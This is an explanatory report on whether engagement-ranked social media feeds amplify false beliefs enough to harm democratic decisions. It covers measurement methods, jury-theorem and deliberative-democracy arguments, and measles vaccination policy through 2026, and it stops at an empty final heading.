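# Does algorithmic amplification of false beliefs harm democratic self-government? Theories and measurements

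## The claim and the measurements it needs

Social media platforms such as Facebook, X (Twitter until 2023), YouTube and TikTok use software called ranking systems to select and order the posts each user sees, because nobody could read everything. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) estimates that X's roughly 42 million daily users write some 400 million posts a day, and that each user reads a few hundred. The large platforms mostly use engagement ranking, which puts first the posts that a user is most likely to like, share, reply to or keep watching. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten such behaviours, including retweeting a post, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. The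 usual alternative is a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

Many people believe that engagement ranking spreads false content and that this damages a society's ability to govern itself. According to *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), the worry became prominent after the 2016 US presidential election, when public attention and congressional hearings turned to the possibility that Russia had used social media to sway American voters. It grew again during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 the World Health Organization declared an "infodemic", health researchers' term for an overload of information in an outbreak or crisis. In 2021 two members of the US Congress reintroduced a bill to make companies liable if their algorithms amplified misinformation that led to offline violence.

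### Five links

The belief packs several claims into one sentence, and each of them could be true while the others are false. Laid out in order, they form a chain:

1. Amplification: a ranking system gives false content more exposure than some baseline would.
2. Exposure: people see enough of that content for it to matter.
3. Belief: seeing it changes what they believe.
4. Opinion and behaviour: the changed beliefs change votes, political opinions or health behaviour.
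5. Collective decision: those changes make a society's decisions worse, or make people less willing to accept them.

The last link covers two harms. Misled voters might choose a policy that they would reject if they knew the facts. Or voters might choose well, but the losing side might reject the result because it wrongly believes that officials rigged the count. *Incorporating Psychological Science Into Policy Making* (2023) emphasizes the second harm, arguing that citizens need to know that the electoral system is fair and that losing today does not rule out winning later.

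No single study covers the whole chain. Each design tests one link or two.

| Design | What researchers do | Links it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Record what a ranking system shows and compare it with a baseline | Amplification |
| Exposure data | Count false posts, or visits to unreliable websites, in people's feeds and browsing | Exposure |
| Survey experiment | Show a false claim to some respondents, chosen at random, and question all of them | Belief; stated intentions |
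| Field experiment | Change real users' feeds, or pay users to stay off a platform, and survey them afterwards | Belief; opinion and behaviour |
| Panel study | Question the same people several times | Belief; opinion and behaviour |
| Natural experiment | Compare places or periods that differ in exposure by accident | Opinion and behaviour; sometimes collective decision |
| Study of people who post | Track how likes and reach change what users write | Amplification, through the supply of false content |

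A finding of no effect therefore applies only to the link the study tested. If an experiment shows that false stories about a candidate leave votes unchanged, readers who already disliked the candidate may still have believed the stories. If an audit shows that a chronological feed carries more false posts than a ranked one, users may still see many false posts from accounts they chose to follow, and may act on what they read. Any resulting harm would be real, but the ranking system would not have caused it. A positive result is limited in the same way, because proof that a system amplifies falsehoods does not establish that anybody believes them.

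### Exposure, engagement and belief

The middle links can be far apart, as one ordinary post shows. Early in the pandemic, a claim circulated that eating garlic prevents COVID-19. Suppose somebody posts it and the ranking system places it in a thousand feeds.

Exposure means that the post appeared on a person's screen. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) counted a user as having encountered a tweet once half of it had stayed visible for half a second. By that rule, most of the thousand are exposed, including many who scrolled past and could not say afterwards what the post was about.

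Engagement means a visible reaction, such as a like, share or comment. If a doctor replies to a post to say its claim is false, and a student shares the post as a joke, the platform logs one reply and one share, just as it would if both people believed the claim. A system that ranks by engagement may then show the post to more people.

Belief leaves no such trace. A retired man reads the post, does not engage with it, and starts putting more garlic in his soup. He now holds a false belief (survey researchers also say "misperception"), meaning one that the best available evidence contradicts. The post has had at most a thousand exposures, two engagements by other people, and one new believer.

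Outside researchers can usually see only engagement, since platforms seldom publish exposure figures. Budak and colleagues warn against using engagement as a proxy for exposure, because people react publicly, with an audience in mind, but do most of their reading in private. To measure belief, researchers have to ask people. *Consequences of Online Misinformation on COVID-19* (2022) describes a survey that measured exposure, belief and behavior in order. Its first wave asked people how often they had heard the garlic claim and three like it, the second measured misperceptions, and the third asked about social distancing and misguided precautions. Even this design relies on people's memory of what they saw.

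Studies also need to distinguish among the outcomes beyond belief. A person can believe a claim about a vaccine without changing their general attitude to vaccination, or say they intend to refuse a dose and then turn up for the appointment. For this reason, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, treats beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour as four separate outcomes.

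### What counts as false

The same statement defines misinformation as information that is "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading, regardless of its source or intention", and this report uses the term in that broad sense. Disinformation is misinformation from someone who knows that it is false. A single post rarely shows what its author knew, and Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) counts both together.

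Their project illustrates measurement by claim. The team collected about 3.3 million posts from six platforms in four countries by searching for keywords on health, migration, climate change, national politics and the war in Ukraine. From these it drew 500 posts per platform and country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views. Professional fact-checkers then judged every selected post. Because of the weighting, the results approximate what people see on these topics, but they do not give the share of falsehood in a whole feed.

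Judging claims one by one is slow, so many researchers rate sources instead. They take a list of low-credibility sources, meaning websites or accounts that often publish false content, and count every link to them. Budak and colleagues point out that this method overcounts false content, because unreliable sites also publish plenty that is true. Lists of fact-checked claims undercount it, because fact-checkers get to only some falsehoods.

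Both methods miss some misleading content. In 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* ran a headline saying that a "healthy" doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination and that the authorities were investigating why. Each part was accurate and the newspaper was credible, but the headline implied that the vaccine had killed the doctor, which nobody had evidence for at the time. Van der Linden and colleagues count the headline as misinformation, but a list of unreliable websites would miss it because the *Tribune* would not be on the list.

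*Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread misinformation* (2022) tests the shortcut of judging posts by their sources. It compares source ratings with researchers' coding of 3,000 posts for false claims. Posts linking to "not credible" sources were about 3.7 times as likely to contain a false claim as posts linking to "more credible" ones, which supports using source ratings to compare groups of posts. But about one in twenty posts with "more credible" links also contained a false claim, and a source list misses all of those.

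### Amplified compared with what

Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure that a ranking system gives a post, which can only be defined against a baseline. Suppose the garlic post reaches 300 of every 10,000 users under the current system, but would have reached 200 under a chronological feed and 400 under the platform's previous ranking system. The current system amplified the post by 50% compared with the chronological feed, but cut its reach by 25% compared with the previous system. *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) noted that several proposed laws in the United States and the European Union used the word without a precise definition, and that some people use it to mean only that a platform showed the content at all.

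Twitter once had an unusually good baseline. When it introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues compared these users with a sample of those on the ranked feed, using what they called the amplification ratio:

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached − 1) × 100%

A value of 0% means a set of tweets reached the same share of both groups, and 100% means it reached twice as large a share of the ranked-feed group as of the other group.

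Other researchers have used other baselines. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) audits X by comparing each user's ranked "For You" feed with the same user's chronological "Following" feed. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) also audits X, but it measures how feeds differ between accounts, comparing what left-leaning or right-leaning test accounts saw with what politically balanced accounts saw. Milli and colleagues used a chronological baseline and also built another feed from the tweets each participant said they wanted to see. Because the baselines differ, a figure from one of these studies can't be converted into a figure from another.

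The chronological feed is the most common baseline, and it is not neutral either. It favours accounts that post often and, as Stray and colleagues observe, has no defence against spam. People also follow accounts partly because the platform recommended them, so the feed draws on a list of accounts already shaped by earlier amplification. A simulation in *The Myth of the Algorithm*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, shows that this can badly distort the measurement. The researchers created 100 artificial accounts with the same range of interests and let a ranking system favour some of them for 50 rounds, while users followed a few of the accounts they saw. Then they measured amplification against a chronological feed. With a small boost still in place, the favoured accounts appeared to get less reach than they should, and even a very large boost barely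 showed up in the measurement.

A second distortion arises because users on the chronological feed still see what their friends on ranked feeds choose to share. This makes the two groups more alike than they would be if nobody had a ranked feed, so Huszár and colleagues expected their figures to understate the true effect.

A later paper, *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023), sets out what a usable measure has to specify. It must name the content and the baseline, and count impressions (times seen) rather than reactions. It must also separate the software's effect from users' behaviour, and state a time period, since people can take three to six months to adapt to a new system. The last two requirements are hard to meet, and I know of no measure that fully meets them.

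### How to read an effect

The later links also need a comparison. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking clearly about misinformation*, treat causation as the difference between a world with the cause and an otherwise identical world without it. Researchers cannot observe the second world, so they have to build a substitute.

Random assignment is the most trusted way to do so. People who see many false posts about vaccines may have distrusted doctors to begin with, so simply comparing them with everyone else would wrongly attribute that distrust to the posts. If researchers instead toss a coin for each of 10,000 volunteers and show the posts only to those who get heads, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics and prior distrust, and in things nobody thought to measure. If their beliefs differ afterwards, the cause is the posts or chance. Some volunteers will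 ignore their instructions; someone paid to leave Facebook may log back in. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as the coin assigned them, whether or not people complied. This keeps the comparison fair but makes the measured effect somewhat smaller.

Random assignment has limits that matter for the collective link. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) imagine researchers making long-time users of the language app Duolingo stop for a week. Their fluency would hardly drop, but that would not show that years of lessons had taught them nothing. An experiment that takes people off a platform for a few weeks may likewise fail to undo the effects of years of use. It also changes the feeds of a few individuals while the society around them carries on as before. Bak-Coleman and colleagues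 argue that such problems usually push measured effects towards zero, though they allow that the error can run the other way.

Studies report effects in different units. If 60% of one group and 58% of the other intend to get vaccinated, the difference is two percentage points. Relative figures can make a small change look large. A rise from two false posts in every hundred to three is an increase of one percentage point, or 50% in relative terms. Whether a small effect matters depends on the decision it could affect. Half a percentage point of 100 million voters is 500,000 people, enough to decide a close election but not a landslide.

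Many outcomes, such as trust or dislike of the other party's supporters, have no natural unit, so researchers measure effects on them in standard deviations (s.d.). A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of one person's answer from the average answer. In an experiment in *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* (2024), participants rated the reliability of false headlines at 3.94 on average when an invented credible source carried them, and at 2.43 when the invented source lacked credibility. Answers within the two groups had standard deviations of 1.10 and 0.83, close to one point, so the gap of 1.51 points is 1.55 s.d. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the first group gave a higher rating than about 94% of the second group. With an effect of 0.1 s.d., which researchers usually call small, that share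 would be 54%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

Chance in sampling also makes every estimate uncertain, and a confidence interval shows how much. In the 2022 study of health posts, coders found false claims in 5.33% of posts from high-quality health sources and in 5.33% of posts from credible traditional media. The first figure is based on 75 posts and has a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 10.42%, while the second is based on 525 posts and has an interval from 3.41% to 7.26%. If researchers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value.

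A null result is one whose interval includes zero, but it does not show that the effect is zero. Two experiments might both estimate the effect of some false posts on belief at 0.02 s.d. If the interval in the first runs from −0.03 to 0.07, even a small effect of 0.1 is unlikely. With an interval from −0.30 to 0.34 in the second, the posts might have misled a great many people or nobody.

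## How false beliefs could spoil democratic decisions

The last step, from changed beliefs to a worse collective decision, is the hardest to observe, and most of the case for it comes from political theory. Theorists have described three benefits of democracy that false beliefs could disrupt. Elections pool the judgements of many voters, public debate lets citizens reason their way to decisions they can accept, and the prospect of the next election gives governments a reason to govern well. These theories predate social media and give ranking systems no special role, so under them amplification matters only if it changes how many people hold a false belief or how far their errors lean in the same direction.

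### Pooling judgements

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet showed how a crowd of mediocre judges can make an excellent decision. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter picks the correct option with the same probability p, that p is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent, so that one person's mistake gives no hint about anyone else's. The probability that a majority of n voters (n being odd) is right is then

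P = sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. As n grows, P rises towards 1.

If 1,001 voters each independently have a 0.53 probability of being right, slightly better than chance, then on average 531 of them vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 16. A correct decision needs 501 votes, so the group fails only if the count falls about 30 or more below its average, which is nearly two standard deviations. The group therefore chooses correctly about 97% of the time.

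A majority can choose correctly even if most voters do no better than chance. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega Sancho, 2021) also describes the "miracle of aggregation", in which most voters guess at random and a few know the answer. If 941 people vote by coin toss and 60 are certain to vote correctly, the random votes roughly cancel out, and the 60 informed votes give the correct side a majority about 97% of the time.

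If 80 of the 1,001 voters in the first electorate believe the same falsehood and it makes them certain to vote wrongly, the group chooses correctly only about 21% of the time. The other 921 are as likely to vote correctly as before, but they cast about 488 correct votes on average, short of the 501 needed for a majority. About 38 of the 80 would have voted wrongly anyway, so the drop in the group's accuracy comes from changing about 42 votes, or 4% of the electorate.

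The damage comes from errors that push votes in the same direction. If the same 80 people had been ignorant and voted by coin toss, the group would still have been right about 96% of the time. Two opposite falsehoods that each misled 40 of them would also have done almost no harm.

The harm also depends on p, the chance that each of the other voters chooses correctly. In a large electorate, the majority goes wrong once the misled share exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). That threshold is just under 6% of voters when p is 0.53 and nearly 17% when p is 0.60, so the 80 misled voters would hardly matter in the second case. Caplan (2008) makes the same point in *Majorities Against Utility* with the example of a vote on war. If peace is clearly the better option, a slight bias towards war will not change the outcome. Above the threshold, however, a larger electorate makes a wrong majority more likely. If 8% of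 100,001 voters held the falsehood and p were 0.53, the majority would almost certainly be wrong.

Real voters' errors are never fully independent, even without a campaign of lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops voters from copying each other's votes but does not make their judgements independent, because they have seen the same evidence and share the same assumptions. A more realistic version of the theorem assumes that shared evidence usually points towards the truth but sometimes misleads. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones under this version, but their accuracy has a limit. If the evidence on one question in five misleads most people, even an enormous electorate will get about one in five wrong.

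The pattern of influence among voters may also affect whether majorities are right. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, modelled voters who repeatedly copy, or sometimes oppose, the people they meet, while a few committed leaders never change their minds. In their simulations, networks with a few highly connected hubs produced more correlated votes and less accurate majorities than networks in which people mostly heard from their neighbours. The model leaves out arguments and evidence, so it cannot show whether discussion helps people find the truth. But it suggests why a ranking system that sends one false post to a million people could do more harm than one that sends each of them a different false post.

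The whole approach is open to two doubts. Many political choices have no option that everybody would accept as correct, even with all the facts. The approach also requires voters to do better than chance, and Romaniega Sancho proved that if one starts with no reason to expect voters to lean towards the right answer, the probability that Condorcet's conclusion holds is zero. If voters did no better than chance, they would have little accuracy for false beliefs to reduce.

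Researchers can still test this theory. If false content harms decisions by this route, people's errors in surveys should lean one way, and exposure to the content in experiments should change votes as well as beliefs. The net change in votes should also be large compared with the margin by which the better option would otherwise have won.

### Ignorance and confident error

Surveys have long shown that most people know little about politics, and the miracle of aggregation offers some comfort about that. Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues (2000), in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*, argued that it comforts us about the wrong problem. They distinguished uninformed people, who have no belief about a fact, from misinformed people, who hold a false belief and feel sure of it. Uninformed people presumably guess when an interviewer presses them, and their guesses scatter.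 Misinformed people may all give the same wrong answer. (Kuklinski and colleagues use "misinformation" for the confident false belief itself, where most later researchers mean false content.)

To see which kind of citizen was more common, they surveyed 1,160 Illinois residents by telephone about welfare, meaning cash support for poor families. About 300 of them took a multiple-choice quiz on six facts and rated their confidence in each answer. Only 3% got more than half the questions right, and 90% were wrong about welfare's share of the federal budget, which was about 1%. Most errors overstated the size or generosity of welfare. On every question, a majority felt very or fairly confident.

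The people who were most wrong were often the most confident. Among respondents who correctly said that 7% of American families were on welfare, 47% were confident in their answer, compared with 74% of those who said 25%. The figures overstate the problem somewhat, since they exclude everyone who answered "don't know" and count near misses as errors. But even when near misses were counted as correct, almost two thirds of respondents grossly overestimated welfare's share of the budget.

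They then tested whether facts would help. Interviewers read the six correct figures to another group of about 300 people, but this group's opinions on cutting welfare were no different from those of people who had not heard the figures. A blunter correction had more effect in a second experiment, with 66 students. The researchers asked what share of the budget went to welfare and what share should, then immediately told half the students the true figure, which was usually lower than both answers. Those students stopped relying on their mistaken estimates and, as a group, supported welfare spending more than the others did. The sample was tiny and the researchers did not check whether the effect lasted, but the result is some evidence that the false belief had been influencing opinions.

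Confidently held false beliefs are worse for a democracy than ignorance, and not only because of how votes add up. Ignorant people may accept a fact when they hear it, while misinformed people already believe something else. Misinformed people may also have more political influence. In the Illinois survey, the strongest partisans tended to be the most misinformed, and Kuklinski and colleagues noted that such people are the most likely to tell politicians what they think.

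*The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), an essay in Cato Unbound by the economist Caplan, extends the argument from welfare to economic policy generally. In one national survey, 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest items in the federal budget, and 14% named Social Security, the far larger state pension scheme. Caplan's other evidence is weaker, because he treats any gap between the public and professional economists as the public's mistake. Among non-economists, 47% thought that "too many immigrants" was a major reason for the economy's problems, while 80% of economists thought it was no reason at all. Economists are probably better judges of this, but the question is less clear-cut than the size of a budget item.

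Caplan also observes that economists were complaining about most of these errors in Adam Smith's time. The Illinois survey also predates Facebook. Widespread and one-sided false beliefs can arise without algorithmic ranking, so anyone who blames amplification has to show that it adds to them.

### Reasoning together

Jury theorems treat voters as separate sources of information, but the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas cared more about what happened before the vote. *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (Habermas, 2022) starts from the problem that modern societies have no common religion to give people a reason to obey laws they voted against. The procedure itself has to give them that reason. Habermas argued that it can if everyone affected can take part as an equal and if the decision depends on the discussion before it. The losers can then suppose that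 the public heard the relevant information and weighed the arguments on both sides. Habermas called this supposition falsifiable, meaning that experience can show people it is untrue.

In this theory, opponents need shared facts. Two people who disagree about how much to spend on hospitals can argue usefully if they agree on roughly how long patients wait. If one of them believes that the health ministry invents the waiting times, they have no agreed figures to argue from. *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* argues more generally that theories of this kind require voters and participants in debate to hold some true beliefs about what the parties stand for and the problems they propose to solve.

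Habermas gave journalists the job of checking and sorting claims before they reach the public. Social media let every reader publish without that filter. Habermas suspected that people who get their news only there were retreating into "semi-public, fragmented and self-enclosed" communication, but presented this as a conjecture. The German surveys in the article show newspapers losing readers as internet use grew, which doesn't show what people believe. Fragmentation is also a different problem from false belief, because two groups could hold only true beliefs and still fail to deliberate if they never discuss the same topics.

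Other philosophers, the epistemic democrats, defend democracy partly because it tends to make good decisions, but they disagree about why it does. David Estlund rejects Condorcet's assumption about voters' competence and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, calls the theorem "too shaky a basis" for democratic authority. His own case requires that public discussion and voting do better than picking a policy at random. Shared falsehoods could push a society below even that modest standard, as they did the 1,001 voters. Estlund still opposes handing power to the well informed, because nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who they are.

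Hélène Landemore relies on jury theorems and on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page about groups that solve problems by taking turns improving on each other's ideas. Romaniega (2023) gives a small example in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. Four policies, a, b, c and d, run from worst to best. One person can see how to get from a to b and from c to d, but is stuck at b. Another can see only how to get from b to c. Starting from a, neither can reach d alone, but they can by taking turns.

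Suppose a third person joins who wrongly believes that c is better than d. Whenever the group reaches d, this person moves it back to c, the first person moves it to d again, and the discussion never ends. The theorem excludes such a person by assuming that everyone ranks the options identically and that nobody ever makes things worse. Romaniega objects that the theorem's conclusion follows mostly from assumptions like these, so we can learn little from it about real politics. This objection is decisive for the question of false beliefs, because a theorem that assumes them away cannot show that debate will correct them.

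According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation usually improves people's judgements by giving them more information, though it can also spread misleading evidence. The theory predicts that a harmful flood of false content would leave opposing camps with fewer agreed facts, make discussion less likely to bring their factual beliefs together, and leave the losing side less convinced that it had a fair hearing. Surveys can measure all three effects, and could show less agreement about facts even if no vote changed.

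### Rewarding and punishing governments

Voters may not need to judge policies if they can judge results. They keep a government that did well and remove one that did badly, which gives the next one a reason to try. This Week in Social Science's *Democratic Citizenship*, which summarises a review of research on citizens' competence, lists holding politicians accountable among the basic duties of a citizen. To do this, voters need to know what happened and whether the government caused it. Voters who wrongly think crime rose will punish a government under which it fell, and voters who blame the mayor for a national recession will punish the wrong person.

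Here too, shared errors are the dangerous ones, as a simple example shows. Suppose each voter can tell a good government from a bad one 60% of the time and votes accordingly. A good government gets 60% of the vote and stays in office, while a bad one gets 40% and loses. Now suppose that a fifth of voters believe a false story about a scandal and will vote against the government whatever it does, while the rest vote as before. The good government gets 48% and the bad one 32%, so both lose and the government has no electoral reason to be good.

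Politicians can also respond to false beliefs before anyone votes. During the 2009 debate over President Obama's health reform, opponents spread the false claim that it would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. The claim became attached to a provision under which Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, would pay doctors for voluntary conversations about end-of-life care. Members of both parties had previously supported the idea. Congress dropped the provision to avoid inflaming the issue, and the government introduced the payments by regulation only in 2015.

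Caplan's essay explains why voters are slow to correct such errors. A person who underestimates the dangers of heavy drinking may ruin their own life, but a voter who is wrong about immigration suffers almost none of the resulting harm, because a single vote rarely decides anything. The harm falls mostly on other people. Some health beliefs are an exception, since people who refuse a vaccine because of a false claim may fall ill themselves.

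If falsehoods weaken accountability, votes for governing parties should track real conditions less closely among people who hold false beliefs about those conditions or about who is responsible for them. Researchers would also expect politicians to adopt or drop policies in response to false claims. This effect is harder to measure because politicians seldom say why they drop a proposal.

### Whether beliefs drive votes at all

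All three theories assume that people's factual beliefs affect what they choose. Many political scientists think the effect is small.

Samuel Popkin and Arthur Lupia, among others, have argued that voters can manage with very few facts by using shortcuts. Someone who can't follow a complicated ballot measure on car insurance may only need to know that the insurance companies oppose it. A party label is a similar shortcut for hundreds of issues at once. On this view, a voter can hold many false beliefs about policy and still vote much as a well-informed person with the same values would.

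Kuklinski and colleagues reply that a shortcut is only as good as the information that goes into it, and that badly misinformed voters could do worse with shortcuts than by choosing at random. This seems right for falsehoods about the shortcut itself, such as a fake endorsement. It is less convincing for falsehoods about policy details, which voters who follow a trusted party may never use. Shortcuts also make votes less independent. If a party's leaders believe a falsehood, millions of followers who never heard it will vote as though they believed it too.

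Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels go further in *Democracy for Realists* (2016). They argue that most people vote out of loyalty to their social groups, then adopt the opinions, and often the facts, that go with their side. If so, correcting a false belief should not change the vote. The Illinois respondents whose views on welfare did not change after hearing the facts fit that prediction, but the students who did respond fit it less well. False beliefs can also matter even if the objection is partly right, since 42 changed votes were enough in the group of 1,001. Loyalty is also a poorer guide where parties take no clear side, as in some referendums and many decisions about health.

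A related objection is that people may first decide that they dislike welfare, or a candidate, and then pick up false beliefs that justify the decision. According to Kuklinski and colleagues, people fill gaps in their knowledge with guesses that suit their attitudes, store the guesses in memory, and later can't tell them from facts. In their survey, beliefs about welfare and opinions on it had a correlation of 0.42 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but the researchers could not determine which caused which. Their simulations of a thoroughly misinformed public, which assumed that beliefs caused opinions and not the reverse, showed large shifts in collective opinion. When they halved the assumed influence of beliefs, the shifts were still big enough to affect policy. That result still depends on beliefs actually influencing opinions, which the simulations could not test.

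If false beliefs are mostly a symptom, fighting them does not address the cause. In Noema's *We Failed The Misinformation Fight. Now What?* (2025), researchers at New York University argue that their field has overstated the role of online misinformation in politics. Even Habermas put little weight on false claims when discussing the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Habermas wrote that Donald Trump's call to the crowd would hardly have worked if political elites had not disappointed many citizens for decades.

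A false belief that someone adopts to justify a political choice can still keep them from changing sides when they have doubts, or persuade a neighbour who had no prior view. Experiments can test, to some extent, whether false beliefs drive choices or only justify them. If they only justify choices, showing a false claim to randomly chosen people should change what those already sympathetic to it say about the facts, but not anyone's votes or policy opinions. If they drive choices, opinions should change too, including among people who had not taken a side.

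Finally, some people who give a false answer in a survey don't believe it. They may say that unemployment rose under a president they despise just to show their dislike. Researchers call this expressive responding, and they try to reduce it by, for example, paying respondents for correct answers. Payment should change the answers of partisans who are only expressing their loyalties, but not those of sincere believers. The method doesn't catch everyone, because some people will still give the partisan answer if the payment is small.

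Expressive answers could inflate both the number of citizens who appear misinformed and how confident they seem, since someone answering to show disapproval has no reason to sound unsure. But such answers do not seem to explain everything, because belief that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen stayed common among Republicans in surveys designed to discourage them. Insincere answers can still have political consequences, because politicians see only the totals. When Congress met to certify that election, Senator Ted Cruz argued for delay by citing a poll in which 39% of Americans said it had been rigged.

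## How a minority's false beliefs can defeat a collective decision

In the jury example, false beliefs did harm by depriving the better option of its majority. But some collective decisions need much more than a majority, so false beliefs can do serious harm even when most people reject them. Measles vaccination fails if roughly one person in twenty goes without it, and an election settles little if the losing side refuses to accept the count.

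### The arithmetic of measles

Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one patient would infect if nobody were immune. For measles the usual estimate is 12 to 18. If a share v of the population is immune and people mix at random, each patient infects on average

R = R0 × (1 − v)

other people. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and dies out when R is below 1. Setting R to 1 and solving for v gives the herd immunity threshold:

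v = 1 − 1/R0

This comes to about 92% for an R0 of 12 and 94% for an R0 of 18.

Small differences in immunity around the threshold have large effects. If a disease has an R0 of 15 and 95% of a town is immune, each case leads to 0.75 others, and an outbreak ends after four cases on average. If 90% are immune, each case leads to 1.5 others, and the tenth round of infection brings nearly 60 new cases.

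Vaccination coverage has to be slightly higher than the threshold, because the vaccine sometimes fails. The CDC (2026), the US public health agency, says two doses of the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) are 97% effective. Dividing the thresholds by 0.97 gives a required coverage of 94.5% to 97.4%, so measles can spread once somewhere between 3% and 6% of people are unvaccinated. The CDC's target is 95%.

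The formula assumes random mixing, but in practice vaccine refusal is clustered. If nine of ten equal-sized towns have 98% coverage and the tenth has 68%, the average is 95%, which meets the target. But with an R0 of 15, each case in the tenth town would lead to about five more. Clustering therefore lets an even smaller group keep measles spreading, though it also confines much of the harm to a few places.

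Vaccine policy is a collective decision. US states require vaccines for school, and most also allow exemptions for religious or personal reasons. A majority may well favour both rules, but both can work only while few parents use the exemption. When more do, some of the harm falls on babies too young for the vaccine and on the few vaccinated people it didn't protect.

### Measles and vaccination in 2025 and 2026

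The CDC counted 59 confirmed measles cases in 2023, 285 in 2024 and 2,289 in 2025. The 2026 total had reached 6,943 by 3 December, according to *Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026). The CDC listed 12 deaths, while state health departments counted at least 15. In the most recent breakdown, 96% of patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status.

On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the measles elimination status that the United States had held since 2000. A country loses that status when one strain circulates continuously for 12 months. Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) reports that Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs on the same day. Canada had lost its status in 2025.

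MMR coverage among kindergartners fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26, according to CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026). If everyone without vaccination records is unvaccinated, the susceptible share of each class rose from about 7.7% to 10.4%. With an R0 of 12, that would raise R among kindergartners from 0.92 to 1.24. With an R0 of 18, R would be above 1 in both years. These figures cover only kindergartners, not the whole country.

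The share of kindergartners with vaccine exemptions rose from 3.6% to 4.2% in a single year. Georgetown CCF's *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026) found that the whole increase since 2019–20 came from religious and personal exemptions, and that MMR coverage was below 95% in all but 11 states.

Exemptions explain only part of the shortfall. If every child without an exemption had received the vaccine, national coverage would have been at least 95.8%. The children with neither an exemption nor proof of vaccination may have missed appointments or lost their records, or their parents may have refused the vaccine without filing a form. These figures do not measure what the parents believed or where they learned it.

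### How health beliefs reach government

A small group of voters can move policy if they care about it more than everyone else does. Suppose two candidates are tied, and 80% of voters want to keep school vaccine requirements. If 4% would switch to a candidate who opposes the requirements, and only 1% would switch to one who defends them, a candidate gains votes by opposing the requirements. Officials face similar pressure between elections. Congress dropped the end-of-life provision in 2009, though the public never voted on "death panels".

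An official who holds a false belief can defeat a collective decision without the support of a majority or a pressure group. ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026) reports that medical organisations have criticised Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, for past statements on vaccines that they say had no basis in science. His department says he continues to recommend the MMR vaccine.

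Since 2025 Kennedy has tried to change federal vaccine policy, with mixed success. In May 2025 he ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2026). He also fired all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and, Newsday reports, put vaccine critics among the replacements. In January 2026 the health department cut the number of recommended childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11, according to Mealey's *Government Appeals Stay Of Changes To Vaccine Schedule, Advisory Committee Makeup* (2026).

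A federal judge suspended the January schedule on 16 March, along with the new appointments and all the new committee's votes. According to the American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026), the reason was that the appointments had probably broken the law on federal advisory committees. The government appealed, and at a hearing in October the appeal judges expressed doubts about the order. One judge could not tell what authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*.

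In August, President Trump signed an executive order that recommended fewer childhood vaccines and three separate injections in place of the combined MMR vaccine. KFF expected little immediate effect, partly because states were moving away from federal advice (*The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, 2026). CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, counted 30 states that no longer relied solely on the CDC and noted that no manufacturer makes the separate injections in the United States (*An executive order, a confirmed director, and 20 straight months of measles*). In October, the health department announced a clinic for people who fall ill after vaccination and proposed paying doctors to report suspected side effects (CIDRAP, *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*).

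Courts and state governments have therefore blocked or softened much of what one official set out to do, but the policies may still affect parents directly. CIDRAP worried that the formality of an executive order would make people question vaccine decisions they had already made, or think that new evidence had prompted the order.

### When the losing side rejects the count

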